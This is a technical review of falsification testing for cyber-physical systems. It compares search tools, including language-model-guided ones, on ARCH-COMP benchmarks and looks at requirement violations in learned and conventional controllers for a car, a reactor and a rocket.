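More control points would include the tap but make the search harder. If an engineer describes the tank's feed temperature by five values, each held for six hours, trying only the highest and lowest setting of each takes $2^5 = 32$ runs. Including a one-hour slug of hot feed requires hourly values, and 30 of those take about a billion runs. Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025) describe the same trade-off for tools that learn from simulated runs in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*. More segments come closer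 to the real signal but increase the amount of data.

The rule for filling in the signal matters too. The yearly ARCH-COMP contest uses two input formats. In the free format, each team picks its own control points and interpolation. The fixed format prescribes them, and for most models the input is a series of constant steps. For the transmission, those steps can change at most every five seconds. Four of the transmission requirements state that the car, once it has shifted into a given gear, must stay there for 2.5 seconds. The 2026 results that Khandait and colleagues report for purely random inputs show how much the format changes the difficulty:

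| Gear that the car must hold | Free format: trials with a violation (mean simulations) | Fixed format: trials with a violation (mean simulations) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 of 10 (923) | 10 of 10 (20.5) |
| Second | 10 of 10 (4.1) | 10 of 10 (74.1) |
| Third | 10 of 10 (18.6) | 10 of 10 (1.5) |
| Fourth | 3 of 10 (932) | 10 of 10 (47.9) |

Neither format is better in every case. An engineer who had tried only the free format would have thought the first-gear requirement almost impossible to break. *On Optimization-Based Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ramezani, 2022) compares ways of generating inputs by how well they cover the range of values, the times at which values occur, and the frequencies in the signal. An engineer can check this coverage before running a search.

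### The basic loop

Nearly every tool runs some version of the following loop:

1. Choose a list of numbers $\theta$ within the allowed ranges.
2. Build the input signal $u_\theta$ from $\theta$.
3. Simulate controller and plant with $u_\theta$ and record the run.
4. Compute the robustness value $\rho$ of the run.
5. If $\rho < 0$, stop and return $\theta$ with its run as a counterexample.
6. If the budget of simulations is spent, stop and report that the search found nothing.
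7. Otherwise, use the scores so far to choose a new $\theta$, and go back to line 2.

In the transmission example, suppose that line 1 produces the near miss, with full throttle at only the first three control points. Line 4 returns about 0.4, so the only information available to line 7 is that this input came close. If line 7 then raises the remaining throttle values to 100, the next run breaks the speed limit and line 5 ends the search.

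Line 3 usually takes most of the time, so researchers compare tools by the number of simulations they need. The tools differ mainly in line 7.

### Random inputs and extreme inputs

Random search draws each $\theta$ independently, without using the scores. It needs no tuning, the runs can go in parallel, and it works well when violations fill a sizeable part of the input space. It fails when a violation needs several values to be extreme at once. In the free-format transmission example, six of the ten numbers (the first four throttle values and the first two brake values) determine what happens before second 20. If a violation required each of these six to lie in the most favourable tenth of its range, one draw in a million would qualify, and 1,500 draws would have about a 0.15% chance of finding a violation.

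Trying only extreme values changes these odds. Ramezani notes that extreme values often falsify requirements, and her thesis includes a method that tests only the corners of the input space, where every number is at its maximum or minimum. The transmission input has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ corners. A corner breaks the speed limit if the four throttle values are 100 and the two brake values are 0, whatever the other four numbers are, so one corner in 64 meets this condition. Corner tests miss any failure that needs a moderate value, such as a throttle setting that holds the engine just under 3,000 revolutions. Ramezani therefore describes a hybrid of corner and random tests, and a line search that favours extreme values but can also try values between them.

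### Searches that learn from the score

Simulated annealing makes small random changes to the current input. It keeps every change that improves the score and sometimes one that worsens it, so that the search doesn't get stuck where no small change helps. CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws a group of inputs from a bell-shaped distribution, then moves and stretches the distribution towards the best of them. Both methods need only the score, and they are worth using when simulations are quick enough to run hundreds of times and the score falls gradually as the inputs get closer to a violation.

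The tool ATheNA uses simulated annealing and adds a hand-written score to the robustness value. For the transmission speed limit, its developers rewarded a high throttle in the first 17 seconds and a low brake in the first 25, which almost describes the counterexample. ATheNA still found no violation in ten trials. This is probably because full throttle takes the speed only 0.2 above the limit, so small random changes rarely bring all the input values close enough to their extremes at once.

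Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far, then uses it to predict a score and an uncertainty for each untried input. The method next simulates the input that looks most promising given both. Choosing an input this way takes more computation than making a random change, so the method is worthwhile when a simulation takes minutes and the input has few dimensions. Ramezani adapted it so that engineers can include prior knowledge of where failures are likely, and so that the search looks for any score below zero instead of the lowest one. The tool Ψ-TaLiRo includes a version called ConBO-LS, which searches for violations of all of a model's requirements at once. It also includes Part-X, which divides the input space into regions and estimates how much of the space violates the requirement.

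ForeSee avoids the scale problem by scoring only one path through the formula, which it chooses by tree search. It tries paths more often when they have produced better results, and runs the optimizer CMA-ES on the selected part of the formula. The method helps with compound requirements but adds little for a single inequality.

Surrogates are fast approximations that replace most of the slow simulations. ARIsTEO is meant for models that take hours per run. It simulates once, fits a simple equation to the result and searches the equation for a violation. When it finds one, it runs the same input on the real model. If the real model meets the requirement, ARIsTEO adds that run to its data and refits the equation. FlexiFal trains a neural network or a decision tree instead. Kundu and colleagues describe the network version, which learns to predict the plant's state from the starting point,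 the input and the time. It can then use attack algorithms written for neural networks, and it prevents the search from returning to false alarms. The decision tree takes less computation to build, and FlexiFal used it in the competition.

FReaK fits a Koopman model, which is linear in transformed coordinates, and uses an optimiser to find that model's least robust run exactly. FalCAuN learns a finite automaton, a diagram of states and transitions, which it can reuse to test several requirements on the same model. But it allows only a few input values: throttle 0, 50 or 100 and brake 0 or 325, set every two seconds.

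A surrogate is useful when a simulation is slow and the plant behaves regularly enough to imitate. However, counting only the simulations it needs can leave out other work. Kundu and colleagues chose the size of their networks by trial and error, based on how often the networks led to a counterexample on a fixed set of test problems, which an engineer with a new plant would not have.

Reinforcement learning builds the input during the run instead of fixing the whole signal in advance. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced this idea, with an agent that observes the system and adjusts the input immediately. The weakness of this approach is its reward, because a "globally" formula is scored by its worst moment. If that moment comes early in a run, the agent's later actions don't affect the score unless they lead to an even worse moment.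 CRLFal, new to the competition in 2026, therefore uses a monitor to calculate after every step how much the current behaviour contributes to a violation, and rewards the agent accordingly. It needs a simulator that can pause and resume, and it trains two neural networks during the search.

### The 2026 competition

Eight tools took part in the 2026 falsification contest. Each team ran its tool ten times per requirement, normally with up to 1,500 simulations per trial, and submitted the inputs it found. Khandait and colleagues then used a checker to confirm that the inputs stayed within the permitted ranges and broke the requirements. The checker does not yet cover every model, and in the previous contest it wrongly rejected several counterexamples for the levitating magnet. Khandait, Lyu and colleagues inspected these by hand and found them correct (*ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*, 2025).

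The table gives results for six requirements with fixed-format inputs. Each cell shows how many of ten trials found a violation and, in brackets, the mean number of simulations in those trials. A dash means no result. GLLMPro is a language-model tool, and the Ψ-TaLiRo column shows results for ConBO-LS.

| Requirement | Random | ARIsTEO | ATheNA | CRLFal | FlexiFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro | Ψ-TaLiRo |
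|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 (30.7) | – | 8 (472.6) | 10 (1) | 5 (1,131.7) |
| Hold first gear for 2.5 s | 10 (20.5) | 10 (13.5) | 10 (85.9) | 10 (40.7) | 10 (77.5) | 10 (34.0) | 10 (36.4) | 10 (10.1) |
| Hold fourth gear for 2.5 s | 10 (47.9) | 10 (31.4) | 10 (119.0) | 10 (23.3) | 10 (102.5) | 10 (40.4) | 10 (161) | 10 (37.4) |
| Speed below 50 for 8 s if the engine stays under 3,000 rpm | 10 (472.2) | 4 (981.8) | 9 (293.6) | 10 (53.3) | 10 (265) | 10 (252.4) | 9 (316.7) | 6 (782.2) |
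| Spacing rule for five cars in a row (CC5) | 10 (37.4) | 10 (33.4) | 10 (91.9) | 10 (4.5) | 10 (450) | 10 (52.2) | 7 (250.9) | 10 (32.2) |
| Steam condenser pressure between 87 and 87.5 | – | 0 | 0 | – | – | 0 | – | 0 |

FalCAuN is missing because it does not support the fixed format. Khandait and colleagues declare no winner, and the table supports that decision, since random search beats at least one specialised tool in four of the six rows. The means also leave out failed trials, which makes tools that often fail look better than they are. In its eight successful trials, ForeSee needed 472.6 simulations on average to find a violation of the speed limit, but its other two trials used all 1,500 simulations allowed without finding one. With those two trials included, ForeSee averaged about 848 simulations per counterexample.

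Other differences between the teams make the columns hard to compare. Ψ-TaLiRo's figures come from the previous year, and ConBO-LS shared one budget of 1,500 among all of a model's requirements. Its companion Part-X found a violation of the speed limit in all ten trials, with a mean of 30.5 simulations, so a purely numerical method can find this violation quickly. The counts also leave out the work of ATheNA's developers, who reverse-engineered each model to write its extra score, and of FlexiFal's developers, who set the size of its data set by trial and error.

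CRLFal has the most striking record among the numerical tools. With a self-imposed limit of 100 simulations per trial, it still found violations in 158 of 160 trials on the transmission and the five cars. It has no results for the fuel controller, the magnet, the condenser or the pacemaker, so we can't tell from this contest whether it would do as well on less familiar systems.

The steam condenser shows that a controller can violate its requirement even when a whole year's tools find no violation. The condenser is controlled by a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from step to step. The tester can vary a single input between 3.99 and 4.01, and the pressure must stay within its band from second 30 to second 35. Every tool that reported a result in 2026 scored 0 of 10, in both formats. A year earlier, FReaK, which did not take part in 2026, had broken the same requirement with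 free-format inputs in all ten trials, after 45.1 simulations on average, and the checker confirmed all ten. The requirement is therefore false with free-format inputs, and the 2026 tools missed the violation. Whether a violation exists in the fixed format is still open.

### Language models as the search algorithm

Two recent tools use a language model for line 7 of the loop. GLLMPro sends OpenAI's GPT-5 a prompt with the requirement, a description of the inputs and the scores of earlier tests. The model returns up to eight new inputs each time. A filter discards any that are malformed, out of range or already tried, and the rest go to the simulator. Only simulated inputs count towards the budget. On the transmission speed limit, GLLMPro found a violation with its first simulation in every trial, while random search had found none in its ten trials.

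LLM-Falsifier, by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, asks for one input at a time and keeps the ten latest tests in the prompt. It starts with no data at all. Besides the scores, its full prompt contains three kinds of information that ordinary optimisers do not use:

- the formula itself, with the names of the inputs and outputs, such as "throttle" and "speed";
- the values of the output signal at the times of the control points;
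- the critical time, which is the moment that determined the score.

For the near miss described above, the prompt includes the fact that the score of 0.419 comes from a speed of 119.6 at second 20. If a formula has nested time operators, the tool traces the score to the innermost one. For example, if $x$ must repeatedly become positive, the critical time is the moment when the value of $x$ determined the score, which may be later than the start of the window that failed.

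Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues ran LLM-Falsifier with OpenAI's gpt-5-mini on 21 requirements from the 2025 contest, with free-format inputs and at most 100 simulations per trial. They ranked tools by falsification rate, then by mean number of simulations. LLM-Falsifier came first on 14 requirements, including two ties. On six requirements, it found a violation with the first simulation in every trial, which a method that starts without information could not be expected to do.

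The "14 of 21" figure overstates LLM-Falsifier's lead over FReaK, the strongest competitor. FReaK found a violation of all 21 requirements in all ten trials. LLM-Falsifier never broke four of them: the first-gear and fourth-gear requirements, a version of the magnet requirement with a wider tolerance, and the steam condenser. LLM-Falsifier's smaller budget does not explain these failures well, because FReaK averaged between 2.4 and 45.1 simulations on those four requirements.

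Where LLM-Falsifier needed the fewest simulations, it often saved only a few. On the requirement that links a speed of 50 to the engine staying under 3,000 revolutions per minute, it needed 4.7 simulations and FReaK needed 6.2. Each round with gpt-5-mini took 81.8 seconds on the transmission, so 4.7 rounds took more than six minutes. Ignoring FReaK's own computing time, saving 1.5 simulations makes up for those six minutes only if each simulation takes over four minutes.

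The gear requirements give a language model little guidance. A gear is a whole number, so the score stays at a fixed level, such as 0.5, until the gear changes, and the history in the prompt looks the same for good and bad attempts. GLLMPro still broke both gear requirements in the fixed format, but more slowly than random search. On the magnet, GLLMPro found a violation in every trial at both the normal and the wider tolerance, after 158 and 170 simulations on average. LLM-Falsifier succeeded once in twenty trials on the same pair. Its limit of 100 simulations may have contributed, but the input formats and the language models also differed.

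### How much comes from names, and how much from memory?

To measure what the extra information contributes, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues ran a smaller model, gpt-5-nano, with four versions of the prompt. The barest version numbers the inputs and gives nothing back except scores. Each later version adds one kind of information. These are the numbers of successful trials, with mean simulations in brackets:

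| Requirement | Scores only | + names and formula | + output values | + critical time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed at most 120 for 20 s | 9 (25.2) | 10 (1.4) | 10 (1.4) | 10 (1.2) |
| Speed at most 50 for 8 s if the engine stays at or under 3,000 rpm | 5 (60.2) | 9 (50.7) | 10 (14.2) | 10 (9.3) |
| Gap between last two of five cars at most 40 | 10 (11.4) | 10 (1.0) | 10 (1.1) | 10 (1.0) |
| Spacing rule for five cars (CC5) | 10 (12.0) | 5 (59.0) | 4 (49.5) | 7 (29.0) |

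Names and the formula help a great deal when the violation follows from common sense. Anyone told to make a car exceed 120 would press the throttle and leave the brake alone, and an open model whose reasoning the researchers could read gave that explanation. So many of the successes on the first simulation come from knowing what a throttle does. That knowledge is useful, but an engineer would have tried the same input after a minute's thought. When the violation calls for a compromise, such as high speed at low engine revolutions, names alone help much less, and the search depends mostly on the values of the output signal.

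The experiment can't isolate the effect of names, because the second version adds the names and the formula together. Adding them doesn't always help, since it made the search for a CC5 violation slower and less reliable. Even without names or formula, gpt-5-nano found inputs that broke the 120 limit in nine trials, while random search never found any. The model may tend to produce round and extreme numbers, which would make its search similar to corner testing.

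The other possible explanation is that the language model had already learned from published papers which inputs work. The transmission benchmark dates from about 2015, and the contest has published reports every year since 2017. The 2025 report includes ATheNA's hints for each requirement, such as keeping the throttle high for the first 17 seconds. Removing the names from the prompt would not fully prevent recall if the prompt still lists the input ranges, because seven inputs from 0 to 100 and three from 0 to 325 are a recognisable pattern.

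The failures are indirect evidence against simple recitation. ATheNA's hint for the first-gear requirement is the most specific, with throttle values of 35%, 0% and 50% and a strong brake, yet LLM-Falsifier never broke that requirement. Neither team reports a direct test. One such test would swap the labels "throttle" and "brake", which should make the results worse if the language model reasons from names but might not if it recognises the benchmark. Another would use a plant that has never been published. The contest's five synthetic models would also help, because their outputs have names like $b_1$ with no physical meaning, but none of the 21 requirements in the LLM-Falsifier study uses them. Until somebody runs such tests, an engineer with a private reactor model can reasonably expect some help from a name like "feed temperature", but not count on success at the first attempt.

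### Choosing a tool and a budget

A sensible first step is to test the inputs the engineers already suspect, then some corners and a hundred or so random inputs. This takes little effort and sets a baseline that every later tool has to beat. If the simulation takes seconds, CMA-ES or annealing with a thousand or more runs is a reasonable next step. If it takes many minutes, Bayesian optimisation or a surrogate makes better use of each run, and a language model becomes worth the added delay, particularly when the signals have plain physical names. ForeSee suits formulas that combine signals of very different sizes. For scores with long flat stretches, FReaK and CRLFal have the better record, though random search is still competitive.

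Using two tools that search in different ways is better than giving one tool twice the budget. On the condenser, several tools with large budgets all missed a violation that a different kind of search found in a few dozen simulations. Some of the budget should also go to a second input format, for example steps as well as smooth curves, or shorter segments.

There is no general figure for how many simulations are enough, but engineers can estimate one for their own plant. If a run of the tank has already peaked at 377.5 K, a limit of 377 K can be broken, so the engineer can test each tool against that limit with ten searches of 500 simulations each. If a tool finds a violation in only three of the ten, a single search of that size that finds nothing is weak evidence that a requirement holds. Ten independent searches would find at least one violation with a probability of about $1 - 0.7^{10}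 = 97\%$.

Searching for a violation of the real 380 K limit will take more than that, possibly far more. When the contest widened the magnet's tolerance from 3% to 4% of the commanded position, ConBO-LS went from succeeding in all ten trials to succeeding in none.

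## What the search found in a car, a reactor and a rocket

The yearly contest compares search tools, but in 2022 Song and colleagues used falsification to compare controllers. They asked whether requirement violations are easier or harder to find in learned controllers than in the conventional ones they replace. Their study appears to be the first systematic comparison of this kind. It covers 32 controllers, nine conventional and 23 learned, for the nine benchmark plants.

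### A hundred random runs, then four searches

In the first stage, Song and colleagues generated 100 random input signals and simulated the controllers with them. They counted the runs that satisfied the hard-safety formula. For the other requirements, they used finer measures, such as the average and largest error. Every plant had at least one controller that satisfied the hard-safety formula in all 100 runs, and for cruise control every controller did. Random inputs could not distinguish between such controllers, so the second stage searched for violations.

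The search used four algorithms from two tools. Breach provided CMA-ES and Global Nelder–Mead (GNM), which keeps a small cluster of inputs and repeatedly replaces the worst one with a better one. S-TaLiRo provided simulated annealing (SA) and SOAR (stochastic optimisation with adaptive restart), which combines a statistical model of the scores with repeated local searches. Each algorithm ran 30 trials per controller, with at most 300 simulations per trial. A controller that never failed therefore went through $4 \times 30 \times 300 = 36{,}000$ simulations.

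The learned controllers are named after their training algorithms. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) trains one network to choose a command and another to estimate the reward that will follow. TD3 (twin-delayed DDPG) uses two such estimates to avoid overestimating the reward. SAC, PPO and A2C train policies that assign probabilities to commands instead of fixing one command for each state.

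The table shows how many of the 30 trials found a violation of the hard-safety formula, with the mean number of simulations in brackets. These means include only the successful trials, according to *RQ2*, the benchmark's web commentary.

| Plant and controller | GNM | CMA-ES | SA | SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, conventional | 3 (187.7) | 16 (101.5) | 2 (148.0) | 0 |
| Cruise control, DDPG | 1 (144.0) | 0 | 1 (147.0) | 0 |
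| Cruise control, TD3 | 25 (107.9) | 16 (30.8) | 0 | 0 |
| Cruise control, SAC | 1 (159.0) | 9 (98.9) | 1 (272.0) | 0 |
| Reactor, conventional | 28 (56.7) | 30 (35.8) | 30 (47.6) | 30 (50.5) |
| Reactor, DDPG | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reactor, PPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reactor, TD3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rocket, conventional | 20 (80.8) | 16 (78.4) | 13 (92.9) | 9 (93.2) |
| Rocket, DDPG | 30 (1.0) | 30 (1.0) | 30 (1.0) | 30 (1.0) |

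### Cruise control

In the cruise-control system, the search chooses how the car ahead accelerates and brakes, and the controlled car must keep a safe distance for 50 seconds. All four controllers violate this requirement. The DDPG controller did so in 2 of 120 trials and the TD3 controller in 41, but these rates measure only how easily the searches find a violation.

The controllers also rank differently depending on the search method. With GNM, the TD3 controller was by far the easiest to break. With simulated annealing, it was the only one of the four that never failed, and with CMA-ES it tied with the conventional controller. SOAR found no failures in any of them. An engineer using only S-TaLiRo would have had reason to pick TD3 as the safest of the four, while one using Breach would have rejected it.

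The small numbers in these rows deserve little weight. If a search has a 1 in 30 chance of success per trial, all 30 trials will fail about 36% of the time, because $(29/30)^{30} \approx 0.36$. The table therefore gives no good reason to think simulated annealing works better than CMA-ES against the DDPG controller, although simulated annealing scored 1 and CMA-ES scored 0.

CMA-ES would have found violations by the TD3 controller more often if each trial's budget of 300 simulations had been split into four fresh searches of 75. Its 16 successes in 30 trials took only 30.8 simulations on average, so at least ten of them must have come within 75 simulations. The other 14 trials used all 300 without success and had probably got stuck. With a success rate of at least 10 in 30 for each short search, four of them would have found a violation about 80% of the time or more, compared with 53% for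 one long search.

The table has only one controller per algorithm for each plant, so it cannot show whether TD3 is a worse way to train a cruise controller than DDPG. Training the same algorithm again from a different random start can produce a different network. Song and colleagues also tried different reward functions and settings and kept the best variants, so the rows differ in more than the algorithm. Across all nine plants, six of the nine DDPG controllers withstood every search, compared with six of the 14 trained by the other algorithms. That difference is too small to establish that DDPG is better, particularly as the other algorithms do not appear on every plant.

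Short training runs may have contributed to the failures. At least one learned cruise controller was trained in 30-second runs, while the formula covers 50 seconds. In the last 20 seconds of a test, the two cars could reach combinations of speed and distance that rarely or never came up in training.

### The reactor

The reactor requirement limits the concentration error late in the simulation to 0.5 while the search disturbs the reaction. The searches made the conventional controller violate this requirement in 118 of 120 trials, usually within a few dozen simulations. They found no violations by any of the three learned controllers in a total of 108,000 simulations.

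Either the learned controllers hold the concentration better, or these searches are bad at finding the faults of neural networks. Song and colleagues stress the second explanation. They conclude from the whole study that falsification "fails to handle several AI-enabled CPS" (cyber-physical systems, meaning machines under computer control) and call for methods that exploit the structure of networks. Their web commentary considers both explanations. *RQ2* takes the reactor's zeros as proof, "to a certain extent", of the learned controllers' performance. Its general discussion suggests that networks produce runs whose scores have more local minima and kinks, which would trap a search that moves by small improvements.

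The benchmark's fuel controller shows that violations can exist even when repeated searches find none. Simulated annealing and SOAR found no violation by the PPO controller in 60 trials, but GNM found one in every trial, after 6.8 simulations on average. Results for the A2C controller were nearly the same. Some of the inputs that GNM tries early, perhaps extreme ones, must cause violations, but the other two searches missed them in thousands of runs.

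But some searches failed on conventional controllers too. CMA-ES found no violation by the conventional wind-turbine controller, though GNM and SOAR found one in every trial, and neither Breach algorithm found one by the conventional fuel controller. At least one algorithm found a violation by eight conventional controllers and 11 learned ones. In 4 of the 32 pairings of an algorithm with one of these conventional controllers, the algorithm found no violation in any of its 30 trials. The same happened in 9 of the 44 pairings with learned controllers. That rate is somewhat higher, but all nine cases come from cruise control and the fuel controller, and the count leaves out any violations that all four algorithms missed. It gives some support to the idea that networks are harder to search, though much less than the reactor's zeros might suggest.

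Several facts favour the other explanation, that the learned reactor controllers are better at this task. The searches can find failures on this plant, since they broke the conventional controller almost every time and also broke a hybrid that switched at random between the two kinds of controller once a second. In the random runs, the TD3 controller had a smaller largest error than the conventional controller, though its average error was worse. The hard-safety formula depends only on the largest error in its window, so the TD3 controller should be harder to break.

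The conventional controller may also have been a weak baseline. In MathWorks' original example, the MPC controller uses a deliberately wrong model of the reaction. Song and colleagues write that they kept the parameters given in each system's documentation, so the benchmark's controller probably uses the same wrong model. The learned controllers were trained on the same simulated plant on which they were later tested. Beating this MPC controller does not show that a network would beat one tuned for this requirement.

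The zeros probably reflect a real difference between these controllers, but they don't rule out a disturbance that could push a learned controller past 0.5. A few more measurements would help settle the question.

The easiest change is to report the lowest score that each search reached, because a table of successes and failures doesn't show how close a failed search came to breaking the requirement. If 36,000 simulations never pushed the error above 0.1, the controller has a comfortable margin. If the error reached 0.49, a slightly better search might find a violation.

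Tightening the limit until a known run breaks it, as with the tank's 377 K limit, would help test the search here too. Suppose the largest late error in a learned controller's 100 random runs is 0.20. If a search can't find a run that breaks a limit of 0.19, then its finding no violations at 0.5 is little evidence that the controller meets that limit. A search that quickly finds errors of 0.3 but never one above 0.5 would be better evidence.

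The 118 counterexamples against the conventional controller, MPC, could also be replayed on the three learned controllers. This would take 354 simulations, little more than a single trial. Any failure would show that the searches had missed a counterexample. Passing would show only that the learned controllers can handle the disturbances that defeat MPC, since a network may have quite different weak points.

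Search methods designed for learned controllers, such as the one by Shi and colleagues, offer a further check, but only a proof could rule out violations. *ARCH-COMP25 AINNCS* (Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest between tools that attempt such proofs for a plant controlled by a feedforward neural network. A successful proof for the simulated reactor would rule out violations of the concentration formula, but not of the 380 K limit in the running example.

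### The rocket

The benchmark's rocket is a disc with two thrusters that moves in a plane. The search picks its starting position, and the rocket must end its flight within 0.5 metres of its landing position. The conventional controller uses model predictive control (MPC) to follow a path planned in advance. The searches found a violation by this controller in 58 of 120 trials, after roughly 80 to 90 simulations on average. Including the trials that found nothing, they ran about 405 simulations per counterexample, which took nearly seven hours at about a minute per simulation.

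The learned lander failed in the first simulation of each of the 120 trials. A search algorithm has no scores to learn from before its first simulation, so the optimisers in the four algorithms contributed nothing to this result.

An algorithm that always begins at the same point could produce such a row by testing one bad starting position 30 times. If the first points were all random and independent, the lander almost certainly fails from more than 97% of the permitted starting positions, because otherwise 120 consecutive failures would be very unlikely. The random runs suggest that the failure is widespread. Song and colleagues list six plants whose learned controllers did well on hard safety in that stage, and the rocket is not among them.

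A failure on the first run therefore reflects how the controller was trained. The lander's reward included a small bonus for each step that brought it closer to the target and a small penalty for speed, to discourage crashes. The formula is more exact and requires the lander to be within 0.5 metres of the target at a particular time. A rocket that approaches steadily but is still 0.6 metres away at the end would collect most of the available reward and still violate the formula. The task was also hard to learn. Of the algorithms that Song and colleagues tried on the rocket, only DDPG produced a controller good enough to include.

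Engineers should therefore score a few ordinary runs against the formula as soon as training ends. If the controller fails those runs, they need to change the reward, the training or perhaps the requirement before searching for counterexamples. They should also check how large the miss is, because the table lists a landing 0.6 metres from the target and one 60 metres away as the same failure. The lander might need only a little more training in the first case but a new approach in the second.

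Both learned parking controllers violated their formula in the first simulation of every trial, and so did the steam condenser's conventional PID controller. Song and colleagues attribute the PID controller's poor results to brief overshoots that take the pressure error past its limit. A PID controller that keeps the error within its limit most of the time can still fail a formula that allows no exceptions, and its designer may never have intended it to meet that formula.

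### Reading a falsification rate

Across all nine plants, the searches found violations in eight of the nine conventional controllers and 11 of the 23 learned ones. The learned controllers failed at a lower rate, but this doesn't establish that they are safer. A falsification rate depends on the formula, the input range and the search as well as the controller, and these totals mix nine formulas of very different difficulty. They also compare conventional controllers as their makers released them with learned controllers that Song and colleagues selected from several attempts.

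Two results for the steam condenser are easy to confuse because they share a name. In this study, none of the searches made any of the condenser's three learned controllers violate a requirement. FReaK did find a violation in the yearly contest, but the contest uses a different network and sets its own input range. Someone could therefore cite one published table to claim that neural control of the steam condenser is safe and another to claim that it is unsafe.

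The wind turbine results are more puzzling. Song and colleagues report that the learned controllers did worse than the conventional one on hard safety in the 100 random runs. Yet the second-stage searches never broke the learned controllers, while three of the four algorithms broke the conventional one. A controller that fails in random runs ought to fail early in a search too, because most searches begin with roughly random inputs. The two stages may have used different inputs, limits or versions of the controllers. Anyone relying on the wind-turbine rows would need to find out which, for example by rerunning the failed random inputs on the controllers in the table.

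Before comparing two rates in such a table, a reader can check whether both searches could choose the same inputs, including how often a signal may change, and whether the formula covers the hazard, which the reactor's does not. The number of separately trained networks behind each row also matters, because a rate for one network is weak evidence about another from the same training program. When a rate is zero, the most useful additional number is the lowest robustness value that the search reached.

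### Newer tests of learned controllers

The falsification contest provides no newer results for a stirred-tank reactor or a lander. The seven models that Khandait and colleagues list for 2026 include the fuel controller and the condenser, but neither of those two systems. *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023), which cites the benchmark, extends falsification by searching over deviations in the system itself.

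Researchers have also tried to make the comparison with conventional control fairer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2026) argues that existing evaluations are often narrow, specific to one application or based on inconsistent assumptions. It compares four learned controllers with a classical one on problems that include flexible machinery, ships and flying robots, and standardises the modelling assumptions, reward design, controller tuning and computing budget. The reactor comparison was not standardised in this way, since one side may have had a wrong model and the other had trained on the test plant.

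Research on learned landing controllers still mostly reports average performance. Sari, Rosadi and Widanto (2025) trained a lander in a two-dimensional simulation with a form of deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates the value of each available command. Their method reduced the final position error from 2.4 to 1.5 metres and the fuel per landing from 850 to 612 kilograms, but an error of 1.5 metres is still three times the benchmark's 0.5-metre limit. The simulations differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the 2022 lander's failure was not just due to one badly trained network, and that 0.5 metres is a demanding limit for this kind of controller.

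The German Aerospace Center has worked on learned control of liquid-propellant rocket engines for six years, according to Dresia. His paper, *A Benchmark for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of Liquid-Propellant Rocket Engines*, presents a benchmark for comparing such controllers. A key difficulty, he writes, is the gap between simulation and real engines, which the shortage of real data makes worse. Dresia thinks an ideal controller would adapt to errors in the simulation. The nine-plant study did not test whether controllers could do this, because it kept each plant's parameters at their documented values.

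## Tests built for neural controllers, and repairing what they find

The searches described so far use one number from each run, its robustness value, which can be a poor guide when testing a neural controller. *Mosaic* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2023) tested a stirred-tank controller trained with DDPG against a stricter limit than the nine-system benchmark uses, requiring the concentration error to stay within 0.35 from second 27 to second 30. Purely random inputs broke this requirement in all 30 trials, after an average of 23.8 simulations. CMA-ES, which uses robustness values to choose its next inputs, broke it in only 18 trials.

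This also helps to explain the benchmark's result for the reactor, where 36,000 simulations never pushed a learned controller's error past 0.5. If Xie and colleagues used the same DDPG controller or a similar one, its late error often exceeds 0.35, which leaves little room below 0.5. Their TD3 controller did better, exceeding the stricter limit in only one trial of 30 each with random inputs and CMA-ES.

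### Why the score can mislead

One reason is that the score can be nearly flat over large parts of the input space. The reactor formula applies only to the end of the run. If the controller recovers from every disturbance in the first 20 seconds, inputs that differ only in those seconds all get almost the same score, so the search has no basis for choosing between them. A network may also respond badly in a small region of states that were rare in its training. Scores may not fall as the search nears that region, so a search that moves by small improvements can miss it.

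Another reason is that very different behaviour can produce the same score. Suppose the tank in the running example peaks at 377.5 K in two runs. In the first, the network lowers the coolant temperature as soon as the tank starts to warm. In the second, it reacts far too late, and the tank stays below 380 K only because the feed happens to turn cold. Both runs score 2.5, but the second input is a much better place to look for a violation.

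### Watching the neurons

A search can get more information by looking inside the network. A neuron is active when its output exceeds some threshold, and neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test has activated. *FalsifAI* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) adapts this idea to controllers by using eight time-aware criteria, which are based on how activity develops during a run. Such a criterion can distinguish a neuron that is active for one step from one that stays active for an hour while the tank warms up.

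The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes FalsifAI as the first coverage-guided falsification method for neural controllers. Its outer loop takes the next input from a queue of promising ones, and its inner loop searches locally around that input for a lower robustness value. If a run's robustness falls below zero, the search ends with a counterexample. If a run passes but activates the network in a new way, its input joins the back of the queue, even if its robustness was unremarkable.

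Tests that monitor neurons require testers to record the neurons' outputs at every step, which the supplier of a sealed controller may not allow.

### A simple program in place of the network

Synthify, the method by Shi and colleagues, replaces the network during the search with a short program that imitates it. The program multiplies each state variable by a coefficient and adds the results and a constant. For a car that follows a road, it is a single line:

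$$\delta = 0.207\,\eta - 0.313\,d - 0.272$$

Here $\eta$ is the car's angle to the road, $d$ its distance from the centreline and $\delta$ the steering command. To find the coefficients, Synthify starts from random values and makes 50 slightly altered copies. It measures how far each copy's commands are from the network's, moves the coefficients towards the better copies and repeats.

Simulated annealing then searches for a violation with the program in control. When it finds one, Synthify runs the same input with the real network. If the network fails too, the counterexample is genuine. If not, Synthify adjusts the coefficients so that the program imitates the network better on that input, and the search continues.

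Synthify also splits requirements that have several parts, because an ordinary search tends to find violations of the easiest part repeatedly. The car must keep its angle within 90 degrees and its distance from the centreline below 2 metres, in either direction, which makes four parts. In 50 trials, the contest tool Ψ-TaLiRo found violations of only the two angle limits. Synthify picks a part at random 90% of the time and otherwise picks the one with the lowest score so far.

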